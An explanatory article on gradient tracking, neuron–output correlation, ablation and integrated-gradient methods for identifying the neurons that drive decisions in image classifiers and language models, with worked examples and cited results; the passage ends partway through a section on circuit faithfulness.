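# Gradient tracking and neuron–output correlation as ways to find the neurons that drive a network's decision

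## Neurons, gradients and what it means to drive a decision

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which are adjusted during training on examples. Its basic unit is the neuron, which takes in several numbers and puts out one. No programmer chooses what a given neuron responds to, so when a trained network misreads a digit or completes a sentence with the wrong date, an engineer has to find the responsible neurons by measurement rather than by reading the code.

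Two measurements are commonly used to rank neurons, largely because they require little computation. *Gradient tracking* records how strongly the output, or the network's error, would respond to a small change at each neuron or weight, during a single prediction or throughout training. *Neuron–output correlation* records how closely each neuron's value rises and falls with the answer over many inputs. Neither ranking settles whether the top neurons actually produce the decision, and stating that question precisely requires a few definitions.

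### A small image classifier

A standard first exercise in the field is to build a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The usual dataset is MNIST, which has 60,000 labeled training images and 10,000 labeled test images, and NumPy's tutorial on the task uses it. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. The network in LibreTexts' *A simple network to classify handwritten digits* feeds these values to a layer of just 15 neurons. The network in 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* ends with a layer of ten units, one for each digit.

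A *layer* is a group of neurons that take the same numbers as input and pass their results on together. It is clearer to use "neuron" only for units that compute something, which excludes the pixels, though both introductions count them as neurons. The *first layer* is then the first one that computes, which here is the 15 neurons that take the pixels directly as input.

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is its *activation* on that input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy layer of three neurons that receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero,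 so the activation is also 0.666. The second neuron's activation is 1.57. The third neuron's sum is about −3.02, so its activation is 0. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations vary from image to image.

The nonlinear function also gives a reason to look at neurons one at a time. Without it, an engineer could apply any invertible linear transformation to a layer's values, undo it in the next layer's weights, and get the same output from a network with entirely different units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word "neuron" only for units that a nonlinearity, or something else in the architecture, singles out in this way.

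The last layer produces ten *output scores* (logits), one per digit, and the network's decision is the digit with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the scores into *probabilities* by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose an image gets a score of 4 for "7", 2 for "1" and 0 for everything else. The probabilities are then about 0.78 for "7", 0.11 for "1" and 0.014 for each other digit. The *expected output*, or target, is the digit on the label, which may differ from the network's decision. The *loss* measures how far the probabilities are from the target. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled digit. Here the loss is 0.25 if the label is "7" and 2.25 if the label is "1", although the network's output is the same in both cases. Measuring neurons against the output can therefore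 pick out different neurons than measuring them against the expected output.

In a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, the neurons are the hidden units of the MLP (feed-forward) blocks. These blocks alternate with attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with its input weights to get an activation, then adds its output vector, scaled by that activation, to the block's output (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026).

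### The gradient, and how one backward pass finds it

The *gradient* of the output score with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the score changes as that activation changes. If we increase the activation by a tiny amount *h* and let the rest of the network compute as usual, the change in the score divided by *h* approaches the gradient as *h* shrinks. The same definition applies if we change a weight instead of an activation, or measure the loss instead of the score.

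Doing this literally would take at least one extra run of the network for every neuron. *Backpropagation* avoids the extra runs. The network first processes the input in the normal direction, and the software stores every intermediate value. It then works from the output back to the input, one layer at a time, with the chain rule of calculus. Write $s$ for the score, $a_j$ for the activation of a neuron, $z_k$ for the weighted sum inside a neuron $k$ of the next layer, $w_{kj}$ for the weight between them and $\sigma'$ for the slope of the nonlinear function. Then

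$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j} = \sum_k w_{kj}\,\sigma'(z_k)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_k}.$$

A neuron can affect the score only through the neurons that receive its output, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients, each multiplied by the connection weight and by how strongly the receiving neuron responds to a small change in its current input.

Feucht and Bau's toy layer can serve as an example, with an invented last step in which the score is 1.5 times the first activation plus 0.2 times the second plus 2.0 times the third. The gradients at the three neurons are then 1.5, 0.2 and 2.0. One layer further back, the input value 0.2 reaches the three neurons through weights of 0.34, −1.22 and −3.33. ReLU has a slope of 1 for the first two neurons, which are active, and 0 for the third, which is inactive. The gradient at that input is therefore 1.5 × 0.34 + 0.2 × (−1.22) + 0 = 0.27.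 While the third neuron is off, no gradient passes back through it, and the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero.

One such backward pass yields the gradient at every neuron and every weight. According to *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015), it typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the function once, whereas *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times. Either way, the factor does not grow with the number of neurons. In a benchmark by Baydin and colleagues on a function of 50 variables, nudging the variables one by one took about 29 times as long as evaluating the function, and the backward method took about twice as long. The backward method needs more memory, because the software has to keep the stored values until the backward pass has used them.

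### Three claims in "this neuron matters"

People who call a neuron important for a decision may mean any of three things, and the toy example is enough to show how they differ.

They may mean that the output is *sensitive* to the neuron. This is a claim about the gradient, and by that standard the third neuron comes first:

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient of the score | Change in the score if set to 0 |
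|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 1.5 | −1.00 |
| Second | 1.57 | 0.2 | −0.31 |
| Third | 0.00 | 2.0 | 0.00 |

Yet the third neuron contributed nothing to the score on this input, because its activation was zero. Its steep slope shows how much the score would change if that activation changed. Multiplying the gradient by the activation corrects the ranking in this example, but only because the score is a linear function of the activations. In a deep network, the slope changes as the activations change. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that gradients remain local measurements even when researchers average them over many inputs, and can misrepresent a component's importance in a highly nonlinear network.

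They may instead mean that the neuron *varies with* the output. This is a claim about correlation, which has to be measured across many inputs. A neuron in the digit classifier that fires on the horizontal bar at the top of a "7" will have a high activation on most images that the network calls "7". The correlation would be just as high if the neuron's outgoing weights were all zero and it had no influence on the answer. Conversely, a neuron with the same large activation on every image correlates with nothing, although the scores might collapse without it.

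Or they may mean that *changing* the neuron changes the output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write this as a difference between two runs. With $F$ for the output score and $\tilde a$ for the value that the experimenter puts in place of the activation $a$,

$$\Delta F = F(\mathrm{do}(a \leftarrow \tilde a)) - F(a),$$

where "do" marks a forced change, as opposed to a value that merely happened to occur. Throughout, *drives* has this sense and no other: a neuron drives a decision if forcing its activation to another value, and letting everything downstream recompute, changes the output. The claim is always relative to a set of inputs and to the value put in. It also depends on the other neurons, since the effect of disturbing one can vary with which others the experimenter disturbs as well, as Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*,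 note in their survey.

Recent work tests these claims separately. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) scores the same units (coordinates inside attention heads, which the paper also calls neurons) in two ways. One score is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer when a unit is set to zero. The other is how much information the unit's activation carries about the input's label, calculated without using the model's output. The two rankings need not agree. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) first ranks internal features by the gradient of the difference between the scores for "True" and "False", then intervenes on them and counts how often the answer flips.

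Zhang and colleagues point out that each intervention normally needs its own run of the network, so intervening on every neuron takes more computation the more neurons there are. Gradients and correlations are ways to pick candidate neurons for intervention.

### Ablation

The usual intervention is *ablation*, which replaces a neuron's activation with a value that no longer depends on the input in the normal way, to see how the output changes. Feucht and Bau describe a network that classifies photographs of scenes, in which one unit (a filter that scans the whole picture) responds to snow. Setting that unit to zero lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%.

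*Zero ablation* is the simplest variant, but zero is hard to defend as a general choice because, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. *Mean ablation* uses the neuron's average activation over some set of inputs. In the toy example, suppose the three neurons average 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0 over other images. Mean ablation then changes the score by −0.25, −0.01 and +2.0, and the third neuron moves from last place to first. Both results are valid, but zero ablation compares the neuron with silence while mean ablation compares it with its typical behaviour. The third neuron was silent on this image, which is far from typical for it.

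Mean ablation can set a neuron to a value it never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half the images and at 2 on the rest has a mean of 1. *Resample ablation* avoids this by inserting the activation from another, randomly chosen input and averaging the effects over many draws. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. A neuron that plays the same role on all of them will therefore appear to have no effect.

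The other input can also be chosen deliberately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as "The parents", which takes "are", and "The parent", which takes "is". Taking the value from the partner sentence changes what the experimenter wants to study and keeps most of the rest the same. This procedure is often called activation patching. Putting the "parent" activation into the run on "parents" tests whether the original activation was necessary for "are". Putting the "parents" activation into the run on "parent" tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce "are". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two tests are not symmetric. It also advises measuring the effect on scores or log-probabilities, because plain probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

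The choice of replacement value can distort an ablation result. Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It can delete information the network needed, which is what the experimenter wants to measure, or it can insert misleading information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one or unlike anything in training. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that did the least damage. They tested GPT-2 small, a small language model, on sentences where it has to supply the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. The rest of the damage from those methods came from the values they inserted. The components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the percentages need not hold for single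 neurons, but they are a good reason not to read the size of an ablation effect as the size of a neuron's role.

No variant of ablation does the least damage in every network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One possible reason is that many neurons in such networks are off most of the time, which would make zero a normal value for them.

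### Neurons that respond to several things

All this is harder because not every neuron stands for one thing. Some do, at least roughly, but others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, AISafety.info shows a neuron in an image network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a plural subject. A layer with *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly so. If most features are absent from most inputs, they seldom occur together, so the network can assign them these overlapping directions with little interference. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to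 represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were common, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent about 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition is distinct from polysemantic neurons, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats it as a possible cause of some of them.

Superposition causes two problems for methods that rank single neurons. A feature spread thinly over fifty neurons may give none of them a high score, and ablating a neuron that represents several features disturbs decisions unrelated to the one under study. Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are in practice. Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons with a single clear meaning were rare in large language models. But Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough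 to control whether Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, chose a singular or a plural verb.

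## Recording gradients when a trained network makes a prediction

To record gradients during a prediction, an engineer runs one input through the trained network, saves the activations, and chooses a single number computed from the output. A standard backward pass from that number gives the gradient at each neuron. The engineer repeats this for many inputs and combines the results into a score for each neuron. The resulting ranking depends mostly on which number the engineer chooses and how they process the gradients afterwards.

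In *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) write the gradient at a neuron as a sum over all paths from the neuron to the output, where each path contributes the product of the slopes along it. A gradient near zero can therefore mean that the neuron has little effect along any path, or that it raises the output along some paths and lowers it about equally along others.

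### Getting the gradients out of the software

Ordinary training already computes the gradients needed. Lo, Cohen and Ding point out in *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks* that backpropagation has to find the gradient at a unit before it can find the gradient of the weights leading into it. Collecting the unit gradients for a whole dataset therefore takes no longer than one training pass over it.

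By default, PyTorch, a common library for building neural networks, stores the gradients of the weights but discards those of the activations to save memory. An engineer can keep the activation gradients by calling `retain_grad()` on a layer's output before the backward pass, or request them directly with `torch.autograd.grad`. If the layer is deep inside the model's code, the usual way to reach its output is a *hook*, a function that PyTorch calls whenever the layer runs.

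An engineer can run many images through the network at once and add up their scores before the backward pass. If the network is in evaluation mode, one image's activations do not affect another's score, so the gradient at each activation comes only from its own image's score. Averaging the loss over a batch of 100 images instead divides every gradient by 100, which distorts comparisons between batches of different sizes.

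Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, also has ready-made tools, but their names are easy to misread. Its guide, *Algorithm Descriptions*, uses "layer attribution" for methods that score every neuron in a layer by its contribution to the network's output, which is the measurement an engineer needs here. "Neuron attribution" methods score the pixels or words of the input by their effect on one chosen neuron. The function `NeuronGradient` therefore shows what that neuron responds to, but not whether the decision depends on it. If the engineer selects a range of neurons, Captum returns a result for their sum, not one for each.

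Captum's *Layer Attribution* page also describes an option to measure at a layer's input or output. For a ReLU layer, these are the weighted sum and the activation, respectively. The silent third neuron in the toy layer has a gradient of 2.0 at its activation but 0 at its weighted sum, because a slightly different sum would still leave it silent. Changing this option could therefore move the same neuron from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

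### Choosing the number to differentiate

The backward pass has to start from one number. Consider again the digit image with a score of 4 for "7", 2 for "1" and 0 for the other digits, where "7" had a probability of 0.78. Suppose three invented neurons feed directly into the scores. Each extra unit of activation in neuron A raises all ten scores by 2. In neuron B it raises only the score for "7", by 1, and in neuron C it lowers only the score for "1", by 1. Their gradients depend heavily on the chosen number:

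| Neuron | Score for "7" | "7" minus "1" | Probability of "7" | Loss (label "7") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: raises all scores | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: raises "7" | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | −0.22 |
| C: lowers "1" | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.11 |

If the engineer differentiates the score for "7", neuron A ranks first, although it cannot change the decision or any probability. It adds the same amount to every score, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, conclude that two networks can produce identical outputs and still have very different score gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by adding the same term to every score of an image classifier, where the term depends on the units in one corner of a late layer. The outputs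 and the heatmaps based on probability gradients did not change, but the heatmaps based on score gradients became strongly distorted.

One remedy is to subtract the mean of all the scores from the score of interest, which cancels anything they share. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, do this on MNIST, reasoning that a neuron that contributes equally to every digit effectively contributes to none.

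Using the difference between two scores also cancels the common part, and it narrows the search to neurons that favor one answer over the other. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for units that made an image classifier favor "sports car" over "convertible". The most influential unit responded to the region around the car's hard top. When they explained "sports car" alone, the top units picked out a wheel and the side of the car, which a convertible has too. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) applies the same approach to a language model, to explain why it fills a gap with "is" and not "are". The engineer has to choose the competing answer in advance, and neurons that affect only other answers are missed. For example, a neuron that keeps the network from answering "9" will not show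 up in the difference between "7" and "1".

Differentiating the probability brings in all the rivals at once. With $p_k$ for the probability of answer $k$ and $s_k$ for its score, the gradient of the probability of answer $c$ at a neuron with activation $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a} = p_c\sum_k p_k\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a}-\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a}\right).$$

This is a weighted sum of score differences, with more weight on the more probable competing classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for heatmaps and uses it to explain why probability-based maps can remove regions that belong to a competing class. But the expression shrinks toward zero as $p_c$ approaches 1, because the other classes' probabilities become tiny.

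The loss has a related problem. For a correct answer $c$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-\log p_c=-s_c+\log\sum_k e^{s_k}.$$

Differentiating the loss with respect to $s_c$ gives −1 from the first term and $e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$, which is $p_c$, from the second. The gradient at the correct answer's score is therefore $p_c-1$, which is 0.78 − 1 = −0.22 in the example. If the score for "7" were about 7.33 instead of 4, the probability would be 0.99 and the gradient would be only −0.01. The network would still choose "7" and neuron B would add the same amount to the score, but neuron B's loss gradient would be less than a twentieth as large.

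On a single image, using the loss instead of the probability of the correct answer multiplies every neuron's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking by size stays the same. But when the engineer averages the loss gradients over images, the network's mistakes dominate. If the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.01, the gradient at that digit's score is −0.99, about a hundred times as large as on an image that it classifies correctly with 99% confidence. The average is therefore useful for finding the neurons behind the mistakes, but poor for finding those behind the network's many confident, correct answers.

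Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but concede that raw scores may work better for methods that take the gradient at one point and so work poorly when it vanishes. For ranking neurons in a confident classifier, a difference of scores or a mean-centred score seems safer, because it avoids both the term common to all class scores and the shrinking of the gradient by softmax.

### Gradient times activation

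A gradient is a slope, and the change in the score also depends on how far the activation moves. If $g$ is the gradient of the score $S$ at the current activation $a$, the first-order Taylor approximation for a new value $a'$ is

$$S(a')-S(a)\approx g\,(a'-a).$$

Zero ablation sets $a'=0$, so the estimated change is $-g\,a$. Gradient times activation therefore estimates how much of the score would disappear if the neuron's activation were zero. The same estimate works for replacing the activation with its mean, or with a value from another input; only $a'$ changes. In language models, this general version is called *attribution patching*. For ReLU neurons, the product $g\,a$ is also the same whether the engineer measures at the weighted sum or at the activation, which removes the ambiguity of plain gradients.

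The estimate dates from the late 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky wanted to prune units from small networks, and defined a unit's relevance as the error without it minus the error with it. To avoid a separate pass through the training set for every unit, they imagined a gate on each unit's output, with 1 for open and 0 for closed, and used the negative of the error's slope with respect to the gate value at 1. By the chain rule, this equals the unit's activation times the negative of the error's gradient with respect to that activation. On a task where one input was enough to get every answer right, the estimate ranked that input far above the others. But it greatly underestimated the effect of removing the input, giving 0.46 when the error actually rose by 5.36.

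Mozer and Smolensky had the same problem with the loss. They trained a network with two hidden units, one of which handled a rule covering 15 cases and the other a single exception. When they measured relevance with the absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With the squared error, which they used for training, the rule unit scored lower than the exception unit, at 0.029 against 0.033. The gradient of a squared error shrinks with the error. Because the network always learned the exception last, that one case still had a noticeable error and outweighed the 15 cases the network had already learned.

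Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine the term that the estimate leaves out. With $\delta=a'-a$ and $h$ for the curvature of the score along the change,

$$S(a')-S(a)=g\,\delta+\tfrac12 h\,\delta^2+\text{higher-order terms}.$$

The curvature of the neuron's own nonlinear function is easy to compute, but it corrects the estimate poorly because most of the curvature arises in the layers after the neuron. Across three families of language models, Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times this local curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

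An additional backward pass gives the full curvature. Zhang and Wang divide the missing quadratic term by the first-order estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, and they correct only the components with high ratios. Wrongly scoring a neuron zero is a worse problem than getting the size of its score wrong, because a neuron with a score of zero never makes the shortlist for intervention. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways attribution patching produces these false negatives.

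### When the gradient is zero but the neuron matters

A simple function is enough to produce a false zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use

$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a).$$

As the neuron's activation $a$ goes from 0 to 1, the output $y$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger $a$. At $a=2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times activation is 0 × 2 = 0. Yet setting $a$ to 0 lowers $y$ from 1 to 0. The output depends on the neuron but has *saturated*, meaning that a small change in $a$ no longer affects it. The curvature at $a=2$ is also 0, so a correction based on curvature at that point would not help.

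Just past a threshold, gradient times activation makes the opposite error and overstates the neuron's effect. For $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ at $a=1.1$, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation gives 1.1, eleven times what ablation would remove. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives a similar example of overshooting, but places the input just below the threshold, where the gradient is zero.

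*Integrated gradients* address both errors by measuring the slope along the whole way from a baseline value $a_0$ to the actual value:

$$\mathrm{IG}=(a-a_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}\Big|_{a_0+t(a-a_0)}\,dt.$$

For the saturated function with a baseline of 0, the slopes at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct answer. For the function with the threshold, the slope is 0 up to $a=1$ and 1 over the remaining 0.1, so the result is 0.1.

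If only one neuron's value changes along the path, this integral equals the difference in output between the neuron's baseline and actual values. Ablating the neuron to its baseline would measure the same difference with one additional run of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues devised the method for changing all the pixels or words of an input together. Each backward pass along the path then gives a slope for every pixel or word, and 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to score them all. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called *completeness*.

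The baseline matters as much here as the replacement value does in ablation. The standard baseline for photographs is a black image. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that every black pixel then gets a score of zero, even in a picture of a blackbird. They also show that Sundararajan and colleagues needed one more assumption to claim that only methods of this type satisfy a certain list of desirable properties. The mathematics therefore restricts the choice of method less than the original paper suggested.

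### Extending the path to hidden neurons

Three measures apply this idea to the neurons inside the network. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ along the straight line $x(t)=x'+t(x-x')$. The activation of neuron $j$ at $x(t)$ is $a_j(t)$.

*Internal influence*, from Leino and colleagues, is a neuron's average gradient over a chosen set of inputs. The set can be a single image, all images of one class, or the points on the path, in which case

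$$\mathrm{Inf}_j=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}\Big|_{x(t)}dt.$$

Averaging the gradient along the path corrects the false zero, because the path includes points where the output has not yet saturated. But the average is still a slope, so a neuron can have a large influence even if its activation never changes, and the sign of that influence can be the opposite of the neuron's effect on the output. In an example by Dhamdhere and colleagues, a unit passes its value straight to the output, and that value falls from 0 to −1 along the path. The output drops by 1, but the unit's internal influence is +1.

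Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed *conductance* to take the movement into account. It follows how each input $x_i$ changes the neuron and how the neuron changes the score:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example just given, conductance is −1, as it should be. The conductances of all neurons in a layer also add up to the change in the output. But the formula requires the gradient of every neuron with respect to every input, and Dhamdhere and colleagues found this so slow to compute that they limited one experiment to 100 images.

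Shrikumar and colleagues removed this obstacle with *neuron integrated gradients*. By the chain rule, the sum over inputs collapses into the rate at which the neuron itself moves along the path:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{da_j}{dt}\,dt\;\approx\;\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}\Big|_{x(m/n)}\left[a_j\!\left(\tfrac{m}{n}\right)-a_j\!\left(\tfrac{m-1}{n}\right)\right].$$

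The engineer takes $n$ small steps from the baseline, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation, and adds up the products. This gives the neuron's conductance without calculating how each pixel affects each neuron. Captum uses this shortcut in its layer conductance function. Its "Neuron Integrated Gradients" function scores the inputs for their effect on one neuron. Its "Layer Integrated Gradients" function scores neurons, but moves their activations in a straight line from their baseline values to their final ones, rather than along the route they take when the input changes.

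The choice of path matters when neurons depend on one another. Suppose the score is the product of two activations, both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The early neuron rises during the first half of the path, and the late neuron rises during the second half.

| Measure | Early neuron | Late neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score under zero ablation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 |
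| Internal influence | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Conductance | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, straight path between activations | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Silencing either neuron removes the whole score, but conductance gives all the credit to the late neuron because the score rises only while that neuron moves. A complete method has to divide a total of 1 between the two neurons, so it cannot match both single ablations, each of which lowers the score by 1. Completeness is a sensible requirement for dividing credit, but here it conflicts with predicting the effect of a single intervention.

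Dhamdhere and colleagues compared ways of scoring filters (groups of neurons with shared weights) in an image classifier that has 5,484 of them. They took the ten highest-ranked filters for each of 100 images and ablated them one at a time. The correlation between score and ablation effect was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for internal influence and 0.07 for the activation alone. They consider the test unfairly favourable to gradient times activation, since ablating one filter at a time closely resembles measuring a gradient. However, that resemblance is a reason to use gradient times activation for predicting the effect of single ablations.

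They also ablated filters cumulatively in order of conductance. The predicted label changed after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. By contrast, ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label on just 5 images, which suggests that ignoring the size of the activations is a serious flaw in that measure.

Integrating gradients does not always improve on multiplying the gradient by the difference from the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues ablated 10% of the neurons in each of two layers of a digit classifier and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the earlier layer, the mean error was 457.9 for neuron integrated gradients with ten steps and 457.3 for the simple product. In the later layer, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. The integrated version took 564 seconds, compared with 14 for the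 simple one. Shrikumar and colleagues still advise against the simple version in most cases because of saturation, although integration did not reduce the error in their test. A method with a modified backward rule did better than both in the later layer.

### Combining many inputs

To find the neurons that matter for a type of decision rather than for one image, an engineer has to combine scores across inputs. Suppose one neuron contributes +0.3 to the chosen score on every image, while another contributes +1 on half of them and −1 on the rest. The averages are 0.3 and 0, so the second neuron ranks as unimportant even though it has the larger effect on every image. This cancellation is common when the images belong to different classes. For example, a neuron that responds to a horizontal bar may support the correct answer on images of "7" and work against it on images of "1".

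Averaging absolute values makes the neuron detectable again, with a score of 1 against 0.3. But the scores no longer show whether a neuron supports or opposes the answer, and they no longer add up to the change in the output. Noise also raises them. If a neuron's gradient fluctuates around zero because of noise, the signed average tends toward zero as the number of images grows, while the average of absolute values settles at the size of the fluctuations. Gradients in early layers can be especially noisy. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which scores pixels instead of neurons, nonetheless found that plain gradient methods consistently depended on taking absolute values.

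Grouping the images by class and keeping the signs often works better. Leino and colleagues averaged each unit's influence over images of one class, for 4,096 units in an image classifier. They then kept the most positive and most negative units and set the others to zero. With this change, the network recognized 71% of chainsaw images, up from 14%. When they chose units by average activation instead, it recognized 21%. For some classes, as few as 1% of the units chosen by influence matched the original network's performance, whereas selection by activation needed at least half. Leino and colleagues chose how many units to keep by searching for the best result, so the percentages are somewhat inflated, but the gap between the two rankings is large.

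The engineer also has to multiply the gradient by the activation for each image before averaging across images. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0 on half the images, and an activation of 0 and a gradient of 2 on the other half. Its gradient times activation is 0 on every image, so the average is 0. If the engineer averages the gradients and the activations separately and then multiplies, the result is 1.

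Differences in gradient size between classes can also distort the result. Lo and colleagues trained a small network to recognize 15 people from photographs and averaged each unit's gradient over the pictures of each person. The largest average was 0.25 for one person and 0.002 for another. Ranking the units by their gradients over all the pictures together would mostly have identified the units that matter for the person with the larger gradients. Saturation could explain this gap if the network's outputs were softmax probabilities, but Lo and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

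They then tested their ranking by removing feature maps (the outputs of the network's filters). The network had 23 maps in three layers and an error rate of 4.88%. For each of five people, they set the maps with the largest gradients to zero one after another, then did the same with the smallest. Removing the ten "strong" maps raised the error over all 15 people to close to 100%. The error was still below 25% after they removed the ten "weak" maps, and for many of the weak sets it stayed under 50% even after they removed 15.

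The contrast is striking, but Lo and colleagues don't report a comparison with removing ten random maps, which might also have crippled such a small network. The ranking also compares maps from different layers. They scored each map by taking a norm of the gradients at all its positions. This norm grows with the number of positions, and maps in earlier layers have more of them. For one person, the four highest-ranked maps were all in the first layer, which has only five. The network stopped recognizing that person when those four were removed, but with only one map left in that layer to carry information from the image, it would probably have struggled to recognize anyone.

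## How well gradient scores find the neurons that matter in language models

Researchers have used gradients to rank neurons in language models since at least 2021, when Dai and colleagues looked for "knowledge neurons" in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They gave BERT factual sentences with a gap and scored neurons by their contribution to the answer. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, applied a similar calculation to grammar in Llama 3 8B, using integrated gradients with ten steps. For each partial sentence, they kept the top 5% of neurons in each layer. From these, they picked the 100 neurons per layer that appeared most often before nouns, and did the same for verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A neuron that scores highly before every kind of word could pass both steps, so they also tested statistically whether it appeared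 unusually often before some kinds.

For a similar reason, the term "knowledge neuron" overstates what a high score shows. If a neuron scores highly on "The capital of France is", the probability of "Paris" responds to that neuron. But the neuron might affect every city name in the same way, in which case it wouldn't store this particular fact. In more recent work, researchers mostly leave such labels for later and test the ranking as a whole. They keep the top neurons, ablate all the others, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

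### Keeping the top neurons and ablating the rest

Arora and colleagues ran this test on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 32 MLP blocks with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total. They counted each neuron separately at each position in the sentence, because a neuron may matter at the subject but not at the word before the verb.

They used singular–plural pairs of sentences in four templates, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". For each template, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs and tested the ranking on 40 others. The top-ranked neurons form the *circuit*, and every other neuron was set to its average activation.

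They measured the model's behaviour as the score of the correct verb minus the score of the same verb in the wrong number. Let $m(M)$ be this gap in the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ the gap when every neuron is at its average. Let $m(C)$ be the gap when only the circuit keeps its own activations, and $m(\bar C)$ the gap in the opposite case, when only the circuit is at its average. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

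A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Confusingly, a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit. This measure is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients, where the scores add up to the change in output. From here on, "circuit completeness" means the ablation test.

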